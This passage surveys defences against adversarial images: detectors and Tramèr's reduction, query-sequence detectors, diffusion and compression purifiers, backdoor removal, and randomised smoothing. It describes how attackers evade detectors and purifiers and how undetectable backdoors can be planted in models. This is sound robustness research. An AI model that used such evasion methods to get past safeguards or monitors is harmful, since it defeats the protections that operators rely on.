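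Xu and colleagues ran these tests only on MNIST, and the dropout case shows that a low success rate can easily result from a weak attack. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) showed that existing attacks, run at stronger settings, readily got past the combined detector with little visible distortion. At best, the method makes attacks more difficult.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

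Tramèr proved that anyone who can reliably reject images altered by up to a given distance can also correctly label images altered by up to half that distance, if computing time does not matter. This is a general reason to doubt strong claims about detectors, since rejecting an altered image seems much easier than labelling it correctly.

Let W be a classifier with a detector. As before, W is robust on an image x with true label y if W(x) = y and every x̂ within distance ε of x gets either y or ⊥. From W, Tramèr builds a classifier K that never rejects anything. Given an input x̂, it works as follows:

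1. Run W on x̂. If W returns a label, return that label.
2. If W rejects x̂, search all the inputs within distance ε/2 of x̂ for one that W does not reject. Return W's label for it.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

Suppose W is robust at distance ε on an image x, and an attacker changes x to some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε/2. If W returns a label for x̂, that label is y, because x̂ lies within ε of x.

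If W rejects x̂, the search cannot come back empty. The original x lies within ε/2 of x̂, and W does not reject it. The search may find some other input x′ first, but the triangle inequality gives

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So x′ also lies within ε of x, where W returns only y or ⊥. W did not reject x′, so it must have labeled it y. Therefore, on every image where W is robust to changes of up to ε, K is correct for every change of up to ε/2. K's accuracy on unaltered images is at least as high as W's, because K returns the same label as W whenever W gives one.

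A one-dimensional example shows why the distance halves. Let x = 10 and ε = 4, so W returns y or ⊥ for every number from 6 to 14. If the attacker sends 12 and W rejects it, K searches from 10 to 14, and any label it finds there is y. If the attacker could send 13, K would search from 11 to 15 and might find a wrong label just above 14.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, with the clean image as the valid message and the attack as the errors. Suppose a sender repeats every bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. Changing one or two bits never turns one valid message into the other, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. But the receiver can correct only one error, by choosing the nearest valid message. With two errors, 000 might arrive as 011, which is closer to 111.

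The result also works in reverse, though the search involved can take a lot of computation. Given a classifier K that is robust at ε/2, a detector can run K on x̂ and search within ε/2 of x̂ for any input that K labels differently. It rejects x̂ if it finds one and otherwise returns K's label. If x̂ lies within ε of a clean image x with label y, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. K labels that midpoint y because K is robust around x. If K gives x̂ a wrong label, the search can find the midpoint, so the detector rejects x̂.

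This detector also rejects a clean image whenever K's label changes somewhere within ε/2 of it. Its accuracy on clean images therefore drops to K's robust accuracy. If K labels 95% of clean photographs correctly but only 79% robustly, the detector answers correctly on 79% of clean photographs. Tramèr states this reverse result for any measure of distance, but the proof needs a point halfway between two images. Such a point exists under the usual distances between images, but not always when distance is the number of changed pixels, because two images that differ in a single pixel have nothing halfway between them.

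### Checking published claims

The theorem gives a quick test of whether a detector's reported results are believable. For each of 14 published detectors, Tramèr added up the rates of false alarms, missed attacks and C's ordinary mistakes. Subtracting the total from 100% gives the minimum robust accuracy that the results imply.

One CIFAR-10 detector had a false positive rate of 20%, missed 19% of attacks and protected a classifier with 5% ordinary error. These results implied a robust accuracy of at least 56%, and therefore that a slow classifier exists with the same accuracy against attacks half as large. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10% robust accuracy at that attack size. The MNIST tests of the same detector let attackers change an image by more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often just replace the digit.

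Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far better than the best then known. Feature squeezing, for example, implied a classifier that would score 67% on ImageNet, while the best in the comparison scored 54%. The detectors' designers had not claimed a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr's main explanation is that most designers tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered all attacks.

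The comparison dates from 2022, and a claim that looked implausible then may be less so now. Anyone applying the test to a new detector should therefore use the current best robust accuracy.

The theorem does not rule out good detectors, and the classifier it constructs is too slow to use. For a small CIFAR-10 photograph and ε/2 = 4/255, each of the 3,072 colour values can take nine settings, so the classifier must search up to about 10²⁹³¹ images. A fast and reliable detector could therefore exist even if no fast classifier matched it. Tramèr doubts, however, that even unlimited computing time would make classifiers robust. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but does much worse on new ones, which suggests a shortage of data. The construction needs no more data than the original detector, so a detector that proved reliable would still be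 surprising.

The argument also assumes an attacker limited by a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it does not cover the attackers described earlier who ignore any limit on distance. It also does not directly cover stickers and other patches. Researchers usually measure a patch's size as the area of a connected region, and two small patches in opposite corners of an image do not combine into one patch of twice the size.

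### Detectors tested against informed attackers in 2026

Some recent detectors include an informed attacker in their training as well as their tests. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave C unchanged and train a second classifier, the verifier, to check its answers. If C labels an image "speed limit", the score is

s(x) = 1 − (the verifier's probability for "speed limit").

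Each label has its own threshold, set so that about 5% of clean images exceed it. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier C. During training, a program repeatedly creates images that fool C and push the current verifier away from the true label. The verifier learns to give these images their true labels. The program also makes the activations in C resemble those of a genuine image of the wrong class, but this mainly improved accuracy on clean images.

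Vashagh and Razavi-Far then attacked C and the verifier together. On CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 8/255 per colour value, the verifier detected about 43% of the attacks that fooled C, with a false positive rate of 5.6%. It did equally well against two attack methods not used in its training, and it substantially outperformed older kinds of detector under attacks aimed directly at them.

The detector stops fewer than half of informed attacks, which may be disappointing, but its figures are believable because they pass Tramèr's test. The false alarms, missed attacks and C's own 7% error add up to about 70%, so the claim implies a classifier with at least 30% robust accuracy at 4/255. That is far below the 79% that Tramèr listed as the best in 2022.

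The verifier did much worse when the researchers limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each colour value. About 96% of these attacks got past it on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, but only 38% did on STL-10, another image collection. Training against one kind of informed attacker therefore did not reliably protect against another.

Detectors that read a classifier's activations normally need refitting when the classifier changes. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) keeps most of the old detector and trains a small adapter to translate the new classifier's activations into the form the old detector uses. In tests on three image collections, with four attacks that targeted the classifier and detector together, the adapted detectors separated attacks from clean images better overall than detectors trained from scratch. Training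 from scratch remained competitive when there was very little data for the new classifier.

Other work looks for a score that does not depend on one attack method. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a detector on examples from one attack, using the responses of models that process both images and text. The detector also separated clean images from those altered by four other attacks well. It did better than the trained detectors of 2017, but recognising a new attack method is easier than withstanding an attacker who has studied the detector.

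Informed attackers now also target detectors that judge a whole set of images at once. *USAD* (2026) describes a test in which the attacker adjusts all the images together to increase the classifier's errors while lowering the detector's statistic. The attacker's objective has the same structure as Carlini and Wagner's, with one part for the classifier and another for the detector.

### Watching a sequence of queries

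Tramèr's theorem concerns functions of a single input, so it does not cover a detector that stores earlier inputs. Storing them helps against attackers who cannot inspect C and have to learn from its outputs. The boundary attack, for example, starts from an image that C already mislabels and moves it step by step towards the photograph the attacker wants to use. After each small step, the attacker queries C and keeps the change only if the label is still wrong. This can take many queries, most of them nearly identical.

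A query-sequence detector, also called a stateful detector, looks for this repetition. It reduces each query x to a short summary f(x), stores it in a history H, and computes

s(x) = the greatest similarity between f(x) and any f(h) for h in H.

A high score means someone recently sent almost the same input. The detector can flag the attack while the attacker is still searching, without having to decide whether the image itself looks abnormal. Xu and colleagues saw this as a major advantage for an online service, because an attacker may need only one success but fails many times first.

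Early detectors that tracked queries kept a separate history for each account, so an attacker could avoid detection by spreading queries over several accounts. Blacklight, a later system, compares each query with those of all users. *AdvQDet* (2024) points out that a longer history makes detection more reliable and attacks harder but takes more storage. If the system deletes old queries to save space, an attacker can avoid detection by waiting between attempts.

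Ordinary users also send similar images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which may show the same empty corridor for hours. Both Blacklight and the account-based method may flag these stills as an attack. Another design counts how many of an account's queries are near the boundary between two of C's labels. This avoids comparing images, but an attacker whose queries reach the boundary may already be close to success.

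Informed attackers can also adjust the direction and size of each step so that no two queries are similar enough to cross the threshold, as *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes. *Enhancing Stateful Detection* reports evading Blacklight with a modified boundary attack. *Query Provenance Analysis* attributes this weakness to comparing queries one pair at a time, and proposes examining how a whole series of queries is related. Attackers then have more to disguise, because each step has to build on what earlier steps revealed.

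An attacker can search for an adversarial image on a substitute model, as Carlini and Wagner did in their limited-knowledge tests. The service then receives only the finished image, so a detector that looks for a sequence of queries has none to find.

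## Purifiers that rewrite the input

A purifier is meant to repair a suspicious photograph, whereas a detector would reject it. This approach is based on the assumption that natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible images, and that an attack pushes an image slightly out of that part. The purifier should move the image back without changing what it shows.

### Compression and trained cleaning networks

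Some of the first purifiers saved the image as a JPEG file and opened it again. JPEG represents each small block of an image as a mixture of patterns, some smooth and some finely detailed, and rounds the amount of each. It rounds the fine patterns most heavily because people hardly notice them. This rounding may remove an attacker's small changes. The method works with any classifier.

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested JPEG compression on ImageNet photographs in *Keep It Real*. A standard classifier labelled 70.3% of unaltered photographs correctly after compression. An attacker who knew only the classifier, and could change each colour value by up to 4/255, lowered accuracy to 65.7%. An attacker who also knew about the compression lowered it to 5.2%, or to 0.3% with a longer search of 400 steps.

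Developers can also train a network to do the cleaning. MagNet's autoencoder learns from ordinary images alone, whereas the network D described by Nguyen, Wang and Sinha (2017), in *A Learning and Masking Approach to Secure Learning*, also learns from attacks. Each training example consists of an image x, its label y and an input x′, which is either x itself or an attacked version of x. Write p(u) for the probability that C gives to the correct label y when it sees an image u. Training minimises

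‖x − D(x′)‖ − log p(D(x′)).

The first part rewards D for reproducing the original image. The second part is small when C assigns the right label a high probability. It is about 0.1 for a probability of 90% and 2.3 for a probability of 10%. Training D on unaltered images as well encourages it to leave them mostly unchanged. Training fits D to C and leaves C unchanged.

This kind of network learns to undo the attacks in its training data. Nguyen and colleagues consider D impractical against attacks that make very small changes, such as Carlini and Wagner's. For those, they propose a separate defence that adds a little noise to C's raw scores. They also suggest alternating between creating new attacks on the combined system and retraining D.

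### Adding noise and taking it away

Diffusion purifiers don't need examples of attacks. They use a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise. To train one, a program takes an image x, picks a step t and mixes the image with random noise z:

x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · z.

The number a_t starts at 1, when the image is untouched, and falls towards 0 as t increases, when almost nothing but noise remains. A network N receives x_t and t and predicts the noise. Training minimises ‖z − N(x_t, t)‖², and subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the original image:

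(x_t − √(1 − a_t) · N(x_t, t)) / √a_t.

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, often over 1,000 steps. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts from the classifier's input instead. It adds noise up to a moderate step (100 in the CIFAR-10 tests), then denoises the result back to step 0.

Suppose the input is x + δ, where δ is the attacker's change. After t steps it has become

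√a_t · x + √a_t · δ + √(1 − a_t) · z.

More noise weakens the attack. With enough noise, the attacked image and the clean one become nearly the same, and the denoiser turns both into a natural image. But the noise also hides the photograph's content. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *ADBM* that accuracy on clean images fell steadily as they added more noise, while robust accuracy rose.

The earlier linear classifier, with its 3,072 colour values, shows how hard the trade-off can be. Diffusion models usually scale colours from −1 to 1, so a change of 8/255 of the range is about 0.063. At a_t = 0.9, the attack shrinks to 0.060 per value, and the typical noise is 0.32, five times as large. But the attack still moves the score about ten times as far as the noise does, because most of the noise cancels out and the attacker's changes add up. The two effects would be equal only if a_t fell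 to about 0.08, where the photograph has a weight of 0.28 in the mixture and the noise has a weight of 0.96. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the denoiser at any level of noise that leaves the picture recognisable.

Li and colleagues respond by retraining the diffusion model to turn a noisy attacked image directly into the clean original, instead of assuming that the noise has made the two alike. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy by 4.4% on average over DiffPure, with similar accuracy on clean images. However, training again requires attacks, as it did for the 2017 cleaning network.

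Running a network a hundred times for every image is slow. Räber and colleagues cite a diffusion purifier that needed over an hour for 100 images, which the classifier behind it could label in half a second. Much of that delay may be avoidable. Li and colleagues tested a denoising method that adds no fresh noise between steps. When they reduced it from 100 steps to one, clean accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 91.8%, and robust accuracy stayed at about 41%. The same reduction lowered the clean accuracy of DiffPure's original method, which does add fresh noise, to 17.6%.

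### How attackers search through a purifier

Most strong attacks follow C's gradient. A purifier can make the gradient useless without removing C's weakness. For example, if it rounds every value to the nearest multiple of 10, then 52 and 53 both become 50. A small change like this has no effect, so the gradient is zero and can't guide the attack. Researchers call this gradient masking.

When the purifier g has no usable gradient, attackers approximate one. They run g on the altered image x̂, compute C's gradient at the purified image g(x̂), and apply that gradient to x̂ as if g had changed nothing. If the gradient shows that brightening a corner pixel would lower C's confidence in "stop", the attacker brightens that pixel in x̂. A more careful attacker trains a second network to imitate g and uses that network's gradient. For JPEG, attackers can also compute the exact gradient of a smooth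 version of the format that two researchers wrote in 2017.

A compression program called Hyperprior shows how misleading the ordinary gradient can be. Räber and colleagues put it in front of an ImageNet classifier and attacked within a budget of 4/255:

| What the attacker did | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| No attack | 78.7% |
| Ignored the purifier and attacked C alone | 48.8% |
| Used the purifier's own gradient | 78.8% |
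| Pretended that the purifier changed nothing | 10.9% |
| Used the gradient of an imitation network | 1.0% |

The attacker who used the purifier's gradient did worse than the one who ignored it, even though extra knowledge should never weaken an attack. The attack worked about as badly when random numbers replaced that gradient, so the gradient gave the attacker no useful information.

An attacker can treat JPEG compression as if it changed nothing, because the compressed picture is close to the original. A diffusion purifier makes larger, structured changes even to a clean photograph, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason the approximation does poorly there. The attacker instead has to compute the real gradient through every denoising step. Software normally does this by keeping all the intermediate results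 in memory, but dozens of network runs produce too many. Checkpointing stores only the image at each step and recalculates the other results when working backward through the steps.

The purifier's randomness is a further obstacle, because a change that fools C after one draw of noise may fail after the next. The attacker therefore purifies x̂ several times and averages the gradients. If r₁, …, r_K are K random draws and L measures how wrong C's answer is, each step of the search uses

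(1/K) · Σ ∇L(C(g(x̂; rₖ)), y).

When K, the number of random draws of the purifier that the attack averages over, is small, the average gradient is noisy and the attack's steps change direction erratically. A large K requires much more compute, which tempts designers who test their own purifiers to use too few draws.

### DiffPure under better attacks

DiffPure's score on CIFAR-10 fell each time researchers improved the attack. Li and colleagues collected the results for a budget of 8/255 per colour value:

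| Attack on DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pretending that the purifier changes nothing | 81.4% |
| The designers' own test, 2022 | 71.29% |
| The protocol of Lee and Kim, 2023 | 51.13% |
| Full gradient, 200 steps, 20 draws per step | 45.83% |

All rows use the same purifier, which kept clean accuracy at about 90%. The last row is Li and colleagues' own attack, which they ran on 512 images. Doubling the number of steps or draws did not lower the score further, so 45.83% is probably close to the lowest score this search method can reach.

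In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in earlier groups' programs. Some attacks averaged too few draws. In others, rounding probably made the program calculate the gradient at slightly different time steps from those it had used to purify the image. After the corrections, an attack of only ten steps lowered DiffPure's score to 48.05%, where another group had reported 62.11%. The 48.05% figure is close to the one from Li and colleagues, and because the two groups wrote their attacks separately, the agreement makes both figures more credible.

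Kassis and colleagues also dispute the usual theoretical argument for the defence, that a denoiser produces only natural images and so an attack cannot survive it. The denoiser is also a neural network, and an attacker can look for its mistakes. An attack that follows the full gradient changes x̂ so that the denoiser outputs an image that C mislabels.

### Sending the same image again

Unlike a deterministic filter, a diffusion purifier uses new random noise each time, so the same photograph may be labeled correctly twice and then incorrectly. If each purification independently has a 10% chance of leading to a wrong label, ten submissions have a 65% chance of producing at least one.

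Kassis and colleagues measured this by purifying each attacked image ten times and counting the defence as successful only if C was right every time. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure scored 17.19% against attacks within the usual budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, with eight purifications and half the budget, the purifiers they tested scored between 12% and 21%. This matters less for a login system that can lock an account after a few failures than for a spam filter, because a spammer can send the same picture as often as they like.

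The defender can use repetition too, by purifying several copies of the input and taking the most common label. This helps with images on which the attack succeeds less than half the time. If each purification fails 10% of the time, the chance that at least six of ten fail is about 1 in 7,000. If each fails 60% of the time, the vote is wrong 63% of the time, slightly more often than a single purification. Voting raised DiffPure's score from 17.19% to 39.45% but took ten times as much computation.

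The same tests overturned one of the best results in the field, the robust accuracy of about 92% on CIFAR-10 reported for MimicDiffusion. This method generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to steer the denoising. The steering uses a gradient, so an attacker has to compute the gradient of a gradient to find out how the input affects the result. Standard software leaves out this second gradient by default. When Kassis and colleagues included it and purified each image 128 times, robust accuracy fell below 5% if every purified copy had to be classified correctly, and to between 25% and 28% if a vote across the copies decided the label.

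### Smooth changes that survive the noise

Voting still left attackers with a problem, since attacks that change each pixel separately look much like noise and a purifier's own noise tends to mask them. Kassis and colleagues therefore looked for changes that spread smoothly over neighbouring pixels, which engineers call low-frequency changes. They adapted a tool for removing watermarks from pictures. It passes the image through a series of filters that replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and every pixel has its own weights. The attacker adjusts the weights, and the picture itself, to minimise

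(C's confidence in the correct label) + c · max(d(x, x̂) − 0.05, 0).

Here d is LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to a person. When d is below 0.05, the second part is zero and the attacker can concentrate on fooling C.

This left DiffPure with about 3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with a vote over 128 purified copies, and 0% on ImageNet with a vote over eight. GDMP, a related purifier that uses the original input to guide the denoising, had less than 0.5% robust accuracy on both datasets.

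These results don't contradict the 45.83% in the table, because the attacks lie outside the usual ε-ball. They can change a colour value by more than 8/255 as long as the picture still looks the same by the LPIPS measure. The LPIPS threshold of 0.05 comes from earlier research. Kassis and colleagues print examples but did not ask people whether they could see the changes. Accuracy still fell to 0.78% when they put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier, so the weakness isn't specific to diffusion.

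### TARO and the case for correcting step by step

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, report a purifier that withstands the smooth changes. TARO does not add a lot of noise and denoise once. It improves the input over several rounds, and in each round it makes two estimates of the clean image. For the fine estimate u₁ it adds a little noise and removes it, which keeps detail but may also keep part of the attack. For the coarse estimate u₂ it adds more noise, which removes more of the attack but also more of the detail. It then moves the image towards

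u₂ + γ · (u₁ − u₂).

With γ = 1, the target is the fine estimate. A larger γ exaggerates the difference between the fine and coarse estimates, so if a pixel is 110 in the fine estimate and 100 in the coarse one, γ = 1.5 gives a target of 115. In tests on CIFAR-10 with the usual budget of 8/255, γ = 1.5 gave 93% clean accuracy and 87% robust accuracy. At γ = 3, robust accuracy fell to 56%, probably because the exaggeration also amplified errors.

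Against the smooth attack, a variant of TARO that adds a learned model of what attackers' changes look like scored 90.1%. An earlier purifier by the same researchers, which also models the attacker's changes, scored 85.4%. DiffPure, rebuilt on a newer diffusion model, and a purifier that denoises in one step both scored 0.0%.

There are reasons to be careful with such a large gap. The designers ran the test themselves, on 64 images, and did not include plain TARO, which lacks the learned model. Their main tests on the ordinary budget also used a shortcut for the gradient. When they attacked through the full purification, on 128 images, plain TARO fell from 88.3% to 71.1%, though the variant with the learned model kept 87.5%.

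Comparison with other classifiers also gives reason to doubt the result. A purifier and a classifier together are a slower classifier, and the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design in the comparison scored 66%. That score reflects years of work on adversarial training, so a 20-point improvement deserves the same suspicion that Tramèr applied to detectors, at least until another group has attacked the purifier.

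In their favour, Wesego and Rooshenas checked TARO for a fault similar to one they found in the testing of CLIPure, another purifier that improves its input in rounds. CLIPure's reported robust accuracy was 91.1%, but the test program had treated part of each round as a constant, so the attack could not account for how a change to the input would alter the purification. When Wesego and Rooshenas restored the missing part, CLIPure's accuracy was 0.0%. When they removed a step that blocks gradients inside TARO's purifier, TARO's best score fell only from 88.6% to 87.1%.

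### Compression that invents detail

Newer compression programs provide a different line of evidence. A program like JPEG is designed to minimise distortion, the difference between the restored image and the original. If it has discarded the texture of a tree's leaves, the safest way to restore them is as a blur. A program trained for realism is also designed to make its restored images, taken together, look like natural photographs, so it fills in invented leaves. These may differ from the real ones, but they give C a natural-looking picture and replace some of the detail that contained the attack.

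Räber and colleagues compared low and high realism within one program, CRDR, which lets the user adjust it. After a ten-step attack with a budget of 4/255, accuracy on ImageNet was 16.3% with low realism and 34.5% with high. Longer attacks lowered both scores. With high realism, accuracy was 23.3% after 50 steps, 20.8% after 100 and 19.2% after 400, so it seems to level off. With low realism, it was 7.7% after 400 steps.

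Part of that gap is unrelated to attacks, because realism also raises accuracy on unaltered photographs from 46% to 62%. But dividing each score by its clean accuracy shows that, of the photographs C labels correctly without an attack, it still labels about 17% correctly under attack with low realism and 31% with high realism. The attack based on an imitation network, which had exposed Hyperprior, did less damage to CRDR than an attack with the true gradient, which suggests that gradient masking is not the explanation at this budget.

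A score of 19% is still weak protection, and at a budget of 8/255 the score after 400 steps was 6.5%. CRDR is fast, needing 1.5 seconds for 100 images, but a classifier that labels only 62% of unaltered photographs correctly would be unacceptable for many uses. Räber and colleagues also put CRDR in front of 11 of the best publicly available robust classifiers, and accuracy fell every time.

### Keeping the purifier secret

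A company might try to protect an imperfect purifier by keeping secret which one it uses. This works fairly well against attackers who don't know that there is a purifier. Wang and colleagues attacked a classifier alone, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, then passed the images through various purifiers. Only 6.0% of the attacks still succeeded after DiffPure, and 19.4% after JPEG compression.

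They then built the attack against a stand-in, a fast diffusion purifier with three denoising steps. Each image took a little over two minutes to make. The images fooled the classifier 63.6% of the time when the defense was DiffPure and 82.2% when it was JPEG compression, although the attacker had never queried either system. This is probably because different purifiers leave many of the same parts of an image open to change, so an attack that survives one has a good chance of surviving another.

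The attack's success depends heavily on the choice of stand-in. An attack built against a simple averaging filter succeeded only 7.4% of the time against a classifier protected by DiffPure, presumably because DiffPure removes changes that the weaker filter lets through. Wang and colleagues infer that switching at random between purifiers may add little protection, since one image can defeat several of them. However, their attacker knew the classifier exactly, so attacks should succeed somewhat less often against a company that keeps both the purifier and the classifier secret.

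### Correcting without detecting

A purifier corrects an attacked input without having to detect the attack. Tramèr's reduction links rejection and correction for changes within a fixed distance. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) studies the link more generally, for attackers and defenders with limited resources. Detection here means flagging inputs on which the model errs while leaving most ordinary inputs unflagged, and correction means giving a right answer anyway. The paper proves that the two are equivalent for classification.

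One half of the equivalence is that any good corrector can be used to build a detector. Suppose a corrector K labels attacked inputs correctly. The detector runs both C and K and flags the input if their labels differ. When an attack makes C wrong, K is right, so the detector flags the input. On ordinary inputs, both are nearly always right, so they rarely disagree. If each errs on 2% of ordinary inputs, the detector raises false alarms on at most 4%.

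This argument works only if each input has a single right answer. In translation, the model and the corrector may give different translations that are both good, so a difference between them is not evidence of an attack. Gluch and Goldwasser construct two generative tasks for which a defender can correct the output but provably cannot detect the attack. The proofs rely on cryptographic assumptions and purpose-built tasks, so it remains open whether the same is true of everyday text generation.

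Earlier work showed that a supplier can hide a backdoor in a model so well that no efficient test can distinguish the model from one without a backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a buyer can sometimes remove such a backdoor without finding out whether the model had one.

The method depends on a pattern in the correct answers. In a simple case, each input x is a string of bits, and the right label f(x) is 0 or 1 according to whether certain bits of x contain an even or odd number of ones. Write x ⊕ r for the string obtained by flipping the bits of x wherever r has a one. Then for every r,

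f(x) = f(x ⊕ r) ⊕ f(r).

The buyer picks a random r, has the model label x ⊕ r and r, and combines the two answers. Each string on its own is completely random, whatever x the attacker chose, so the trigger reaches the model only by chance. If the model is wrong on 1% of random strings, the combined answer is right at least 98% of the time for every x, including every trigger. Repeating this with new random strings and taking a vote makes errors rarer.

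Goldwasser and colleagues prove results of this kind for labels that are close to linear or polynomial functions of numerical inputs, among others. Nobody knows a similar rule for photographs. Adding a random picture to a photo of a stop sign doesn't produce a picture whose label would help recover "stop".

The two results are compatible because they use "detection" for different things. Gluch and Goldwasser say that correcting a classifier implies detecting bad inputs, while Goldwasser and colleagues correct a model without anyone being able to tell that it has a backdoor. The buyer can still detect bad inputs by comparing the model's direct answer for x with the corrected one and flagging x if they differ. But a backdoor raises this flag only once somebody submits a trigger, and an honest model's ordinary mistakes raise it too.

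## Filters with a mathematical guarantee

Randomised smoothing, like the backdoor removal just described, changes the input at random and takes a vote. It needs no pattern in the correct labels, so it works for photographs, but its guarantee is weaker. The outcome of the vote stays the same for every input within a certain distance, even if that outcome is wrong.

To label a photograph x, the wrapper makes many copies of it, adds fresh random noise to each, runs C on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise δ is Gaussian, which means that every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves by an independent amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. With unlimited copies, the wrapped classifier would be

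W(x) = the label c with the highest probability that C(x + δ) = c.

A real system has to estimate this from a limited number of copies. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a procedure that returns ⊥ when the winning label's lead is too small to be statistically convincing. At the paper's usual setting, the chance of returning a label other than W(x) is at most 0.1%.

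### The certified radius

Suppose C labels noisy copies of x "stop" with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Cohen and colleagues proved that W then answers "stop" for every input closer to x than the certified radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28, because 90% of the distribution lies below 1.28.

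With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R = 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64. An attacker could reach that distance by changing one colour value by 163/255, or by changing all 3,072 values of a small photograph by 0.64/√3,072 ≈ 0.012 each, which is about 3/255.

The proof is based on the classifier C that would help the attacker most. The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, and moving the input by a distance d shifts the whole cloud by d. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the vote can change. The vote changes most when C has a straight boundary perpendicular to the shift, with "stop" on the side of x and another label beyond it. This puts the wrong label on the points whose probability rises by the largest factor when the cloud shifts.

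Along the attacker's path, the cloud is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. For 90% of it to lie on the "stop" side, the boundary must be 1.28σ, or 0.64, from x. After a shift of d, the share of copies labelled "stop" is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

With the worst-case boundary, a shift of 0.3 leaves "stop" with 75% of the vote, and a shift of 0.64 leaves it with 50%, at which point it can lose. Any other classifier with the same p leaves "stop" with at least as large a share. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone, because the classifier might have that worst-case boundary.

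Smoothing does not make the linear classifier from earlier any more robust. W gives the same labels as C, and R equals the true distance to the boundary, which is 0.90 for a photograph with a score of 0.5. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves the photograph by 1.74, so that attack still works. Smoothing can help a neural network more, because the network may have small regions close to x where it gives wrong answers, and the vote averages these out.

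Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates a lower bound from a sample, usually with 99.9% confidence. Even if all n copies receive the same label, the bound is only 0.001^(1/n). For σ = 0.5, this limits the certified radius to 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.60 with 10,000 and 1.91 with 100,000.

### Removing the noise before classification

An ordinary classifier's training data contains few images this noisy. With σ = 0.5 and 3,072 values per image, the noise typically moves an image by 0.5 × √3,072 ≈ 28, over 40 times the radius of 0.64 that it helps to certify. As a result, C mislabels so many of the noisy copies that p is low even for an easy photograph.

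Researchers measure the result by certified accuracy, the share of test images that W labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports a certified accuracy of only 4% at a radius of 0.5 for an unmodified ImageNet classifier. Cohen and colleagues had reached 49% by training the classifier on noisy images, but their method requires replacing C.

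Salman and colleagues instead put a denoiser D in front of C, so the votes are the labels C(D(x + δ)). The theorem holds however the noisy copies get their labels, so D and C together count as one classifier and the formula for R stays the same. Unlike the purifiers described earlier, which are meant to find or undo the attacker's change, D only has to remove the noise that the wrapper added.

Salman and colleagues trained some denoisers only to reproduce the original image, and others also to make C give the cleaned copy the same label as the original. The second kind left strange artefacts in the pictures but produced higher certified accuracy. On ImageNet, D raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33%, or to 31% when the developers could not look inside C and trained D on substitute classifiers. In a test on 100 images, with 100 noisy copies of each, the denoisers also improved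 the certified results for commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, did away with training altogether by using an existing diffusion model as the denoiser. They choose the step t at which the model expects the same proportion of noise as the wrapper adds:

σ² = (1 − a_t)/a_t.

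The model's pixel values range from −1 to 1, so noise of 0.5 on the usual 0-to-1 scale becomes 1, and a_t = 0.5. The model then estimates the clean image in a single pass. Denoising over many steps produced sharper images, but the model invented some of the detail, and C recognised these images less well. With one pass and an unmodified classifier, certified accuracy on ImageNet reached 71.1% at radius 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier certified defence.

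### What the guarantee covers

The wrapper treats every input the same way, malicious or not, so it needs no examples of attacks and no definition of a suspicious input. The guarantee holds for every change smaller than R, including changes made by attacks that nobody has invented yet. It holds even if the attacker knows C, D and σ, as long as they don't know the random noise that the system is about to draw. DiffPure's score fell whenever somebody found a better attack, because testing with attacks gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. A certified score is a lower limit, so a better attack can't reduce it.

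The wrapper can also use the guarantee without the original image. It computes R around the input x̂ that it receives. If an attacker made x̂ from an image x less than R away, W gives both the same label.

Many attacks make larger changes than that. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 per value allows a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74, nearly three times the radius in the example. The gap is wider for ImageNet photographs, which have 150,528 values at 224 × 224 pixels. Within a radius of 0.5, a change spread evenly over all of them can alter each value by only a third of one colour level. The ImageNet attacks on purifiers described earlier could change every value by four levels, a distance of up to 6.1, so the certified accuracy of 71.1% does not apply to them.

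Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures stay recognisable under heavier noise, which allows a larger σ and so a larger radius. But some changes are still far larger than any radius in these experiments. For example, a sticker that covers 20 × 20 pixels and shifts each of their colour values by half its range changes the image by about 17.

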